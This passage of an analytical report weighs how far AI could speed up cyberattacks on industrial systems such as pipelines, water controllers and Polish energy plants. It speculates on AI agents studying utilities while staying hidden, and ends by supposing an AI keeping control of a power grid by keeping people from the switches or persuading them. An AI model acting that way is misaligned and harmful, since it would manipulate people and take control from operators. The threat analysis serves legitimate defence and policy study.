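| Colonial Pipeline | Eight days | Owner stopped the pipeline for five days | Nothing, for disruption; knowledge and time, for control |
| Water controllers | Unknown | About 180 homes without water for two days | Knowledge of each site |
| Polish wind and solar farms | At least three weeks | Remote control lost; generation continued | More sites, and knowledge of how to stop them |
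| Large Polish heating plant | Up to nine months | None | Malware that escaped detection |
| Smaller Polish heating plant | 11 days | Turbine and water treatment briefly stopped | Knowledge and time |

More attempts would clearly have helped only at the wind and solar farms, where the goal was disruption. Attackers more often lacked knowledge, some of which AI can now supply. Much of what Sandworm spent months learning is in manuals and technical standards, which a language model can read in minutes. A model that checked the 2016 malware against the control system's documentation might well have caught the reversed addresses. Models have also completed an attack on a simulated industrial network, though nobody was defending it.

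To learn how a particular plant works, an attacker has to steal its diagrams, work out which controller runs which machine, and find out where the diagrams are wrong. An AI agent could do much of this once inside the network, and many agents could study many utilities at the same time. No state has had enough specialists to do that. It would be a large change, but it would consist of many deep intrusions, each needing a capable agent that could stay hidden.

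The Polish attacks include a small example of what a weaker model contributes. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturer. The program overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting everything.

AI does less to shorten the stages of an attack whose length depends on the machinery. A centrifuge takes the same time to wear out whether a person or an AI controls it, and an attacker who can't test commands on similar equipment has to risk testing them on the target. There seems to be no public case of an AI agent controlling a real industrial plant.

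People can also work around an attack by operating equipment by hand, as workers did in Ukraine and Aliquippa. The attackers could not have prevented this by knowing the software better. To keep control of a power grid, an AI would have to keep people away from the switches or persuade them to leave the switches alone.
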